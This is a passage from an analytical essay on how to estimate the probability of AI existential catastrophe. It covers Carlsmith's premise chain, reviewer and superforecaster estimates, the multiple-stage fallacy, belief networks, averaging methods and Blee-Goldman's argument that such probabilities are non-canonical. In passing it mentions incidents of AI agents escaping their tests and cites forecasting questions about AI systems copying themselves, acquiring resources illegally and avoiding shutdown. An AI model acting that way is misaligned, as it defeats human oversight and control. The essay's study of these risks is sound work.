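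In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. As Bates points out, he doesn't seem to have published the changes to the premises behind the new figure. He could have doubled the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, or raised each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value. These two changes would reflect different beliefs about the world, so other people can learn less from the new total than from the old one.

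As in the three-claim chain, the total excludes any route to catastrophe that skips a premise. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith knows such routes exist, so he treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking systems that don't fit the premises. He does not count human misuse of AI at all. If the 95% of cases outside the chain carried a 1% risk, the total would rise from 5.1% to 6.1%.

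### How far small changes move the total

If someone gives all six premises the same probability, the product is 1.6% at 0.5 each, 11.8% at 0.7, and 53% at 0.9. Raising every input from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the product by about 7.5, and hardly anyone can tell by introspection which of those two inputs better fits their belief about something that has never happened.

Carlsmith ran a similar test on himself. His low estimates for the premises gave an overall probability of about 1%, and his high estimates gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. His figure of 5.1% is therefore too precise, even when rounded to 5%.

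These tests move all the inputs in the same direction. If each input were instead too high or too low by a factor of 1.4, independently of the others, the errors would partly cancel and the total would usually be wrong by a factor of around 2.3. But a person who is too optimistic about one premise is probably too optimistic about others. Carlsmith found that drawing the inputs at random from ranges narrowed his results a little, but he warns that this misses some of the correlations between inputs.

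The sensitivity of the product isn't a reason to guess the total directly, because someone who says "5%" without writing down any steps relies on much the same beliefs and can't see how much each one matters. In Carlsmith's estimate, becoming certain that people will be able to build APS systems would raise the total only to 7.9%, whereas becoming certain of both premises he put at 40% would raise it to 32%. If he is roughly right about the rest, the arrival date of advanced AI is one of the less important inputs, unless an early arrival also makes the later premises more probable.

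### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the model and fill in their own probabilities. The totals from the twelve public reviews range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of almost four million. The median is between 2% and 3.5%, fairly close to Carlsmith's total.

The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They discussed the premises as a team and gave their final answers in May 2023. Here are their medians beside Carlsmith's original numbers and those of two reviewers. The "high" reviewer gave the largest total of anyone who answered all six questions.

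| Premise | Original model | Low reviewer | High reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
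| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Total each gave | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

The two reviewers give nearly the same probability that people will be able to build such systems, and the same probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems are much harder to build, and by a factor of 190 on whether the damage would grow into disempowerment. Those two premises account for most of the gap between their totals, which can't be learned from the totals alone.

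More surprisingly, the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Together, their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. But they were far more confident than he was that people would then contain the damage. So evidence about how powerful AI will become or how hard it is to make safe is less likely to change their minds than evidence about whether people can regain control after a serious failure. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests are only slightly relevant to whether people can regain control.

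People may also read the same premise differently. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and that two people who disagree about one may mean different things by it. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, but a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, by the same date. The definitions differ, but perhaps not by enough to explain the gap.

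### Do long chains push the answer down?

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating probabilities the Multiple-Stage Fallacy and thinks people shouldn't use it at all. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and put his overall chance at 2%. By the following spring, Trump had got through four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

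According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply stages tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't fully imagine how much they would have learned if all the earlier stages had happened.
- They forget that an outcome can come about without some of the stages.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so they can make any outcome look improbable just by listing more stages.

The mistake of not learning enough from earlier stages can be large. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 20% chance that a candidate has strong support, in which case he gets through each stage with a probability of 0.9. Otherwise the probability is 0.4. Before the race starts, his chance at any one stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But his real chance of getting through all six is

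$$0.2 \times 0.9^6 + 0.8 \times 0.4^6 \approx 0.11$$

because the same hidden fact affects every stage, much as a common cause can make several safeguards fail together. Once he has got through four stages, he probably does have strong support, and his chance of getting through the other two is 72%.

A forecaster with these beliefs could sensibly start at 11% and end up at 72%. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* similarly allows that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. It says his error was more probably in thinking that Trump would still have at best an even chance at each remaining stage after four successes.

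Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities, so his method doesn't build in this error, but he admits that he and others may not have imagined the earlier premises vividly enough. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

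Nate Soares used the three-premise version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage problem and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover. His answer shows that a chain of premises leads to a low total only for people who are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95%.

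Some reviewers would prefer to reverse the argument and list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If six such requirements each get a probability of 0.7, the chance of survival is 11.8% and the chance of catastrophe is 88%. A forecaster who answers 0.7 to every question could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 12% or 88%, depending on whether someone else worded the questions as requirements for catastrophe or for survival.

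If multiplying does push answers down, people should give higher totals when they answer directly, and some evidence suggests they do. The high reviewer in the table gave a total of 65%, though the six answers multiply to 44%, and the superforecasters gave 1%, though their medians multiply to 0.2%. Bates surveyed 42 people with a modified version of the six steps, which asked about the risk once somebody has invented AGI. Their direct answers averaged 23.2%, while the averages for the separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. Part of each gap could come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and multiplying group medians doesn't generally give the median of the individual products. Nobody knows whether the direct answers are better, either. In the survey, the gap is small compared with the disagreement among reviewers.

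Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, defends the method. He had used it to estimate how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) is to work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), he argues that a person who estimates something large and uncertain all at once doesn't have much to go on, and that building a model makes her think through the steps. He had used conditional probabilities, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down like this all the time. But a commenter doubted that anybody could properly condition each of Kaufman's roughly thirty steps on all the earlier ones.

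Six steps are easier to manage than thirty. A forecaster can guard against the other two mistakes by adding the missing routes and trying the argument in both directions. If the two directions give answers as far apart as 12% and 88%, she learns that her inputs weren't considered judgements.

### Larger networks

Researchers in the MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) project placed Carlsmith's chain inside a larger network. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on belief networks for AI risk, reproduces a diagram of it that David Manheim published in 2021. The chain supplies an "inside view", the probability of catastrophe if its account of how the world works is correct. Another part of the network supplies "outside view" estimates, which don't depend on the details of that account. A third part sets the weight of each view, and the network combines them into one credence.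 With invented numbers, a person who puts 80% of the weight on an inside view of 5% and 20% on an outside view of 1% would get 4.2%. The weighting lets her allow for the possibility that the whole account is wrong, but she has to choose the weights by judgement too. In 2022 Bates was still waiting for MTAIR to supply better numbers than those from the survey.

In 2022, a specialist in modelling complex inference, who doesn't claim to be an expert on AI, objected that a chain gives every claim a single cause, when most events have several causes and one cause can affect several steps. An incentive to build AGI, for instance, makes it more probable both that someone builds it and that someone uses it. So he joined the claims in a belief network, in which many of them have several causes and several effects. He took most of the inputs from published estimates by AI experts and others, and ran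 simulations so that the result would reflect the disagreement among those estimates.

| Misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether or not anyone builds AGI by 2070 | 1.7% ± 1.3 | 6.5% ± 4.3 |
| If someone builds AGI by 2070 | 5.3% ± 3.4 | 11.2% ± 6.9 |

"Misaligned" here means that the AGI's goals conflict with what people want. Moving the deadline from 2070 to 2100 nearly quadruples the estimate in the first row, so people may quote different totals only because they have different dates in mind. The spread also leaves out some uncertainty, since it covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about which arrows belong in the network.

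One of his simplified examples shows both the value and the limits of adding arrows. He starts with a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. Then he adds incentives. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with an incentive and 5% without one, and the chance of an incentive is 60%. The result is 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%. He concludes that the simpler version overestimated the risk, but that doesn't follow. The new numbers imply a 56% chance that someone builds a feasible AGI, which contradicts his original 80%, and either figure could be wrong. If he meant the 80% to include the effect of incentives, perhaps he should have raised the 90% or the 60% instead. The larger network exposed a conflict between his judgements, but he needed some other reason to choose between them.

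*Context and Theoretical Foundations* is part of an attempt to use software to turn written arguments about AI risk into belief networks. This could save a lot of work and make it easier to compare experts. The inputs would still be judgements, because the software would only collect numbers that people had already guessed. The chapter also shows how easily people introduce errors when they copy a model. Citing MTAIR, it gives the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65% and their product as about 5%. Those aren't the probabilities in his report, and their product is 6.4%.

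The chapter also reproduces a small network from 2024, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about events that people could observe well before any catastrophe. The experts gave AI a 17% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They gave a 54% chance that by 2050 people would shut down an AI system for seeking power. They would raise their 17% to 23.4% if that happened and lower it to 10.5% if it didn't. All of these numbers are judgements too, unlike the test scores and crime records in some models of AI misuse. But at least one of them concerns an event that people can check, and the experts have said in advance how much they would learn from it. They would not learn very much, since the shutdown would raise their odds on extinction by about half.

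### Bates's 1.6% and the choice of average

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund seeking arguments that might change its estimates of AI risk. The 42 people in the survey gave an average risk of 23.2%, but Bates's best estimate is 1.6%. The difference comes from how one summarizes uncertain answers.

Bates adapts a method developed by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, in which each step has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose there are three steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. There are eight combinations:

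| Number of steps at 0.9 | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. But the risk is below that average in seven of the eight combinations, and below 1% in four, because a single improbable step makes catastrophe improbable. Bates applies the same reasoning to the survey answers and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

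The pattern is real but, as Bates says, it depends on the assumption that catastrophe requires every step to happen. If survival required every step instead, the same calculation would produce mostly high-risk worlds. Mixing different respondents' answers to successive steps can also lower the result, as in the earlier example of two experts.

A person's credence shouldn't necessarily be low just because most possible worlds have a low risk. If a computer repeatedly picked a survey answer for each step independently and multiplied the answers together, the ordinary average of the products would be about 18.7%. To get a summary as low as 1.6%, you have to give the many low products far more influence than they have in an ordinary average.

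In the simplest case of the dispute, a person thinks making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of these risks is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.4%.

A bet should follow the arithmetic mean. In a thousand situations that look the same to her, about 500 would carry a 0.1% risk and produce half a catastrophe on average, while the other 500 would carry a 20% risk and produce about 100. That makes 100.5 catastrophes in a thousand, or 10.05%. If she charged $1.41 for a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs, she would be selling something worth $10.05.

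She would also be open to a Dutch book. By her credences, a ticket that pays $100 if making AI safe is hard and catastrophe happens is worth $10, one that pays $100 if it is easy and catastrophe happens is worth 5 cents, and one that pays $100 if catastrophe happens in either case is worth $1.41. A bookmaker could sell her the first two for $10.05 and buy the third from her for $1.41. The first two together pay out exactly when the third does, so she loses $8.64 whatever happens.

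The geometric mean is easier to defend when the two numbers are different people's opinions and a third person wants to combine them. It works best with odds. The odds for 0.1% and 20% are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 63. If both people learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the geometric mean becomes 10 to 63, whether the third person combines their opinions before or after the evidence arrives. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, she would get 53% if she combined first and 36% if she combined afterwards. This is a reason to consider the geometric mean for forming a credence from other people's opinions, but not for using it on one's own credences about whether making AI safe is easy or hard.

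A critic of single-number estimates illustrates a problem with the arithmetic mean by describing a cosmologist who has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that someone will switch off. Pressed for numbers, he gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred ranges, from between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ up to between 10% and 100%. His median estimate is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the arithmetic mean is 1 in 230, and a newspaper reports that figure as his prediction. About nine tenths of the mean comes from the top range.

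The cosmologist's arithmetic is correct, so if he doesn't believe the 1 in 230, he should change the inputs. Giving a 1% chance to a risk between 10% and 100% is a substantial claim that "I don't know" doesn't support. The same is true of the person with the even chance, whose 10% comes almost entirely from the possibility that making AI safe is hard. If she gave that possibility 5% instead of 50%, her 10% would fall to about 1.1%. For much the same reason, Bates recommends more research on whether making AI safe will be easy, and less on when AI will arrive.

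## Would unlimited computing power produce one right number?

Kinney's argument is about how long a calculation takes, so it doesn't apply to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. She would see everything her beliefs imply, and she could consider every theory that can be written as a computer program. But another reasoner with the same computing power and the same evidence might still arrive at a different probability of AI catastrophe.

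*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (Blee-Goldman, 2026) argues that unlimited computing power would not produce one right probability of AI catastrophe. It is a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, not a peer-reviewed paper, though it has a long mathematical appendix. Blee-Goldman calls a probability canonical if it stays about the same under every reasonable scientific framework, given the available evidence. The probability of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits lead everyone to the same narrow estimate. The post argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not canonical, partly because present evidence isn't enough to decide between rival theories, and partly because no program can recognize a permanent catastrophe when it simulates one.

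### Two models that fit the same history

Suppose one model of how AI develops puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 90%, and another puts it at 1%. Anna thinks the first model is eight times as probable as the second, and Ben thinks the reverse. Anna's credence in catastrophe is 8/9 × 0.9 + 1/9 × 0.01, or about 80%. Ben's is 1/9 × 0.9 + 8/9 × 0.01, or about 11%. How their credences then change depends on how well each model predicts the evidence Anna and Ben share.

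| Likelihood ratio in favour of the safe model | Anna's credence in catastrophe | Ben's credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral evidence) | 80% | 11% |
| 2 | 72% | 6% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a thousand to one would nearly end their disagreement, while a ratio of two to one would barely reduce it. Blee-Goldman argues that all our observations of AI so far belong in the first row. Another year without a catastrophe adds data, but both models predicted it, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the starting odds determine the answer. The post calls this evidential screening.

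Economists call this result partial identification, which means that data can confine a quantity to a range but not to a point. Charles Manski developed the theory. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people a yes-or-no question, and 60 say yes, 20 say no and 20 refuse to answer. The share who would truthfully say yes is between 60% and 80%. If a fifth of people always refuse, polling a million would leave a range just as wide, and a pollster who reports 70% has added an assumption about the people who refused. Similarly, if the 90% model and the 1% model both fit everything we know, the data confine the probability of AI catastrophe only to between 1% and 90%, and anyone who names a number inside that range has added an assumption.

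### Solomonoff's prior

Anna and Ben had no particular basis for their starting odds. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way of choosing them, now the standard picture of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The reasoner treats every theory as a computer program that outputs predictions, and halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit in its shortest program. A theory whose program is three bits shorter than its rival's starts out eight times as probable. The reasoner then updates on the evidence by Bayes' rule. Theories that predict badly become less probable, and among theories that predict equally well, the simpler one stays more probable.

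No program can calculate these probabilities exactly. That would require determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. The prior is therefore uncomputable, which is a more serious obstacle than the NP-hardness Kinney relies on. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says that nobody can implement such a predictor, although it may serve as an ideal to approximate. Blee-Goldman assumes that the reasoner can compute the prior anyway.

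However, the ideal doesn't give a single answer, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that plays by the rules of chess can be very short in a language with a built-in command for chess, but may need hundreds of lines in another. Anna's odds of 8 to 1 could come from a language in which the dangerous model takes three bits fewer than the safe one, and Ben's from a language in which it takes three bits more, without either of them having made a mistake. According to *Solomonoff induction*, the probabilities that two versions of the prior give to a particular sequence of events can differ by any factor.

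Blee-Goldman illustrates this with two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building highly capable AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable about people who welcome an approaching asteroid because it might make them immortal. An AI that deceives its makers might have a short description in a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts, while institutions that adapt might have one in a language built around Bostrom's. Blee-Goldman admits that neither man has written such a language, and Bostrom's paper tries every risk from 1% to 99% rather than arguing for one. The example shows two people who see a decision differently, but it is less clear that they would assign different probabilities because of that.

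The invariance theorem limits how far apart two people's credences can be because they use different languages. Someone can always write a translator from one language into the other, and no theory's shortest program grows by more than the translator's length. In practice the limit is very loose. If the translators allowed a total swing of 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, Anna could start with odds of 1,024 to 1 between the two models and Ben with 1 to 1,024. Their credences would then be 89.9% and 1.1%, almost as far apart as the models.

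A reasoner who considers every theory, including many moderate ones, moves toward the middle only in proportion to the credence the moderate ones get. Suppose Anna and Ben each give half of their credence to a third model, which puts the risk at 20%, and split the other half as before. Anna's estimate of the risk falls to 50% and Ben's rises to 15%. Blee-Goldman's theorem about large gaps covers only cases where moderate models get very little credence, or where a change of language moves whole clusters of theories up or down together. AI may be such a case, but the post doesn't establish that it is.

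Solomonoff's prior is reliable in the long run whatever the language. A theory that starts 20 bits behind needs evidence favoring it by about a million to one to catch up. A weather forecaster who gets new evidence every day will eventually collect that much, but there is no long run of AI catastrophes to learn from.

### Is the evidence really neutral?

The argument works only if the dangerous model and the safe one predict the same history. The appendix derives what follows from this assumption but contains no proof that it holds for AI risk. Yet according to the post, even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged.

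That claim is wrong for most dangerous models. If Anna's model spreads its 90% evenly over the years to 2100, it implies a risk of about 3% a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would then have a probability of 0.73 under her model and 0.999 under Ben's, which favours Ben's by about 1.4 to 1. Reaching 2101 without one would favour Ben's by about ten to one. If the 3% risk continued, the chance of a thousand such years under Anna's model would be less than one in ten trillion. But Blee-Goldman is nearly right for now. Many people who worry about AI expect danger only once AI systems become much more capable than people, and on that view, quiet years before then are not evidence of safety.

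Some philosophers have also suggested that our record of survival may be misleading, just as a survey of living soldiers would understate the dangers of war, because nobody could look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the histories that nobody survives to observe the anthropic shadow. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that these histories don't bias estimates from the historical record. If that is right, years without a catastrophe are ordinary but weak evidence.

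Survival is also not the only thing the models can disagree about. A theory on which AI systems tend to develop aims of their own should predict more rule-breaking in tests than one on which they mostly do as people intend. Suppose the dangerous model gave a 60% chance of something like the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their tests, and the safe model gave 30%. The incidents would double everyone's odds on the dangerous model. Anna would go from 80% to 85% and Ben from 11% to 19%. (The 60% and 30% are invented, and it is hard to get honest figures after the event, when both camps can remember having expected it.)

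A defender of the post could reply that some rival model always fits the past perfectly. For example, Ben's safe model could be given an extra instruction that makes everything go wrong in 2040. The new program would be only a few dozen bits longer and would predict exactly the same history up to 2040, so no evidence before then could tell the two apart. But the same is true of asteroids. A program could follow the normal laws of motion until 2040 and then send a huge rock at the Earth, and no telescope could rule it out in advance. If such programs were enough to make a probability non-canonical, asteroid estimates would be non-canonical too, which Blee-Goldman denies.

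The difference seems to be that no astronomer takes the altered laws of motion seriously, while serious people hold both views about AI. This difference is important, but it reflects the current state of AI research rather than a theorem about information, and further research could change it.

A commenter on the post made a similar objection, using the example of intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. If they saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they could work out from physics that it would probably kill them. Similarly, the commenter argued, we can learn a great deal about AI from what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics. When people argue about AI catastrophe, they question one another's models of these things, and someone with endless patience could settle the question. That person could even simulate, atom by atom, a million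 civilizations building superintelligent AI and count how many survived.

Blee-Goldman agreed about the meteor because the aliens understand the mechanism that threatens them. In the AI debate, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Blee-Goldman also granted that one camp may predict some present facts more accurately than the other, but argued that each can adopt the better parts of the other's theory. If Ben has the better theory of economics, Anna can adopt it and keep her view of catastrophe. More computing power doesn't create evidence, either. An ideal reasoner doesn't know the true laws of the universe, so she has to average over every universe that fits what she has seen.

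I think the reader's objection is the stronger here.

Anna and Ben presumably accept the same physics, which governs computers and brains as much as meteors. They disagree about AI mainly because neither can calculate what that physics implies for something as complicated as a society with superintelligent machines. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could. She would still be unsure about details she hadn't observed, such as the exact state of everyone's brain, so she might not reach a single number. But much of the disagreement between real people would disappear, so assuming unlimited computing power makes the post's conclusion harder to defend.

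### One event, opposite conclusions

New evidence can also move two camps' estimates in opposite directions. In Blee-Goldman's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One camp concludes that AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it, and raises its estimate of the risk. The other lowers its estimate because it expects the shock to make governments take the risk more seriously.

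Suppose two people both start at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and agree that the news about capabilities alone should double the odds to 2 to 3. One thinks the political reaction will reduce them by a tenth, so her odds become 1.8 to 3, a credence of 38%. The other thinks it will reduce them by three quarters, so his become 0.5 to 3, a credence of 14%. Two people can therefore start with the same credence and disagree after the same news without either reasoning badly.

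This fits awkwardly with the idea that Anna and Ben hold the same two models and differ only in their starting odds. If each model gives the event a definite probability, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same in any language, so Anna and Ben must shift their odds in the same direction. Their odds can move in opposite directions only if "the dangerous model" is actually several models that they weight differently. This is probably the case for real people, whose theories are seldom exact enough to give the event a definite probability.

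Blee-Goldman treats the gap between two camps as a random walk, in which some events narrow it and others widen it. Odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 8 are six bits apart. If each event changes that gap by one bit, and one event in ten widens it, the camps need 7.5 events on average to agree. They need 60 if 45% of events widen the gap, and 300 if 49% do. If more than half do, the camps tend to drift apart for good. Nobody has measured this share for AI, and it could change over time. In the example of the security flaws, the two people disagree about how governments will react, and within a year or two they can see who was right.

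### No program can recognize a permanent loss

The post's other argument concerns the event itself. A common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To find its probability, the ideal reasoner might simulate a vast number of futures and count those in which the loss occurs. To count them, she needs a program that, for each simulated future, eventually stops and outputs yes or no.

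Because the program has to stop, it can read only a finite part of the future. Suppose it reads 10,000 years. In one future, AI systems take over in 2080 and people never regain any power. Another future is identical for those 10,000 years, but a century later people recover everything they had lost. The program has read the same thing in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Reading a million years doesn't help, because another pair of futures differs only after a million years. The same problem arises for a program that sets its own stopping point.

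Whether a loss in a simulated future is permanent is uncomputable in the strict sense, so no amount of computing time would settle it. This is even harder than Turing's problem of whether a program will stop. Someone watching a program that stops will eventually know that it has, but someone watching a simulated future can never tell whether a loss is permanent, because a recovery may come later and another loss may follow it.

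Blee-Goldman also proves that a program can make fewer mistakes only by becoming longer, and that no computation can supply the extra bits. Whoever writes the definition has to supply them, so the probability would again depend on that person's framework. But the proof supports this conclusion only weakly, because the minimum error it establishes halves with every added bit. Thirty bits, or about four letters of text, reduce that minimum by a factor of a billion. A real program could make far larger errors, but the theorem gives no reason to expect errors big enough to affect a figure such as 10%.

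Nor does a person always have to sort futures one by one. Imagine that people have lost power to AI systems, and that in every century afterwards they have a 10% chance of regaining it for good. The probability that they never do is exactly 0, because 0.9 multiplied by itself forever shrinks to nothing. Now let the chance of recovery halve each century, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The probability that they never recover is

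$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

Both calculations are easy, although no program could classify the individual futures. But the answers are far apart, which should worry a forecaster. The two models are the same for the first century and differ only in their assumptions about a distant future that nobody can observe in time. Blee-Goldman's conclusion that "permanent" makes a probability depend on one's framework therefore still holds, but for a simpler reason than uncomputability.

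### Extinct by 2100

If the definition of catastrophe includes a deadline, a program doesn't have to simulate an endless future. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a forecasting website, asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. A program can run each simulated future to the end of 2099, count the survivors and stop. It also has to judge whether AI was the cause, which is hard but doesn't take forever. Even a distant deadline is enough. The 2023 project with the sceptical and the worried forecasters counted some collapses only if they lasted a million years, and a program could still stop after simulating those years.

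*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a theorem about an ideal predictor's forecasts of events that a program can recognize within a fixed number of future steps. If the true process always keeps the probability of such an event within some computable range, say between 10% and 30%, the forecasts approach that range as observations accumulate. Like the guarantee for logical induction, this one covers only an endless series of forecasts, and any single forecast can be badly wrong.

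Questions with deadlines also leave out some catastrophes. The Metaculus question excludes an extinction in 2101, even if people lost control of AI in 2090 and could do nothing to prevent it. It also excludes a world in which eight billion people live comfortably under AI systems they can never remove from power, which is an AI catastrophe because most of humanity is permanently disempowered. A forecaster could ask whether people will still be able to remove AI systems from government on 1 January 2100, but the answer would only show whether people had that power on that day, not whether they had lost it permanently.

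Some definitions are meant to keep the idea of permanence without requiring an endless wait. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define the event by what eventually happens or by what people could expect at the time, and whether it is a loss of potential or of expected value. If the definition uses expected value, the catastrophe has happened once the expected value of humanity's future has fallen far enough, which people could in principle judge on a given date. But expected value is calculated from probabilities, and Greaves asks which kind of probabilities to use. Two people with different frameworks could look at the same world in 2100 and disagree about whether the catastrophe had already happened.

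### What forecasters expected to learn by 2030

Real forecasters don't have two exact models and a prior, but researchers can ask them what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2023 project, which *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes. The institute brought together 22 people, split between domain experts who were worried about AI and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. It asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible.

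After eight weeks of discussion, the groups' estimates were about 20% and 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point.

The groups could still learn a lot from the answer, because even a very informative question can do badly on this measure. Suppose both groups give a "yes" a 30% chance. The worried group's forecast would rise to 30% after a "yes" and fall to 15.7% after a "no", while the sceptics' would rise to 0.3% or fall to 0.04%. The gap would then be 29.7 points after a "yes" and about 15.7 after a "no". Weighted by their chances, these average 19.9 points, the same as the gap at the start. Each group's possible forecasts have to average out to its present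 one, so when both agree on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap can't change unless one of the answers might leave the sceptics with the higher forecast.

To expect a question to bring them together, the groups need to disagree about the answer. Suppose the worried group gives a "yes" a 60% chance and would go to 28% or 8%, while the sceptics give it 10% and would go to 1% or 0.02%. The gap will be 27 points after a "yes" and 8 after a "no". By the worried group's own probabilities, it will hardly shrink, from 19.9 points to 19.4. By the sceptics' it will halve, to 9.9, because they expect a "no" that brings the others down. (All the figures in these two examples except the starting forecasts are invented.)

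So the 5% may partly reflect agreement about the next few years. Either way, it supports Blee-Goldman's practical claim that the evidence people expect soon won't settle the matter, but not the stronger claim that no evidence could. The participants were also guessing in 2023 how they would react, and people may change their minds more than they expect when they see something happen.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests why questions of this sort miss so much. People who disagree often think with different basic concepts, so a question that matters a lot in one person's model may not fit naturally into another's. The two groups in the project did favour different questions.

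They were much closer about the long run. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the more thought-provoking results. This question covered more harms as well as a longer period, so the date can't explain the whole difference. Still, a deadline of 2100 seems to turn a moderate disagreement about AI into a very large one, perhaps because the sceptics expect everything to happen more slowly.

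The institute also tried to improve the questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked for events that would change a person's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100, and arranged these events in simplified belief networks. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their forecasts, and the researchers used these estimates to compare the new questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. On average, the new questions that would be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones.

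That is a large improvement over questions not designed for the purpose, but the answers would not necessarily bring sceptics and worried people closer together. The shutdown of a power-seeking AI system, for instance, would raise the experts' odds on extinction by about half. The same increase would take a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.18%. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence would be equally strong for both, but the gap between their probabilities would grow by six percentage points.

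### Agreeing in advance on precursors

Blee-Goldman's remedy is for rival camps to agree on observable precursors. They might agree, for example, that before any AI catastrophe an AI system would have to acquire $100 million worth of computing resources illegally and on its own. Public health experts can similarly agree that a new pandemic has to begin with sustained transmission from person to person. Besides agreeing that the precursor is necessary, the camps have to say beforehand whether seeing it would raise or lower their estimates. Otherwise, one will treat it as a disaster in progress and the other as a useful warning.

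Two people can change their estimates in the same direction but by very different amounts, so they also need to agree on roughly how probable the precursor is under each model. Suppose Anna and Ben settle on a 40% chance that it occurs by 2030 under the dangerous model and a 10% chance under the safe one.

| By 2030 | Anna's credence in catastrophe | Ben's credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before they know | 80% | 11% |
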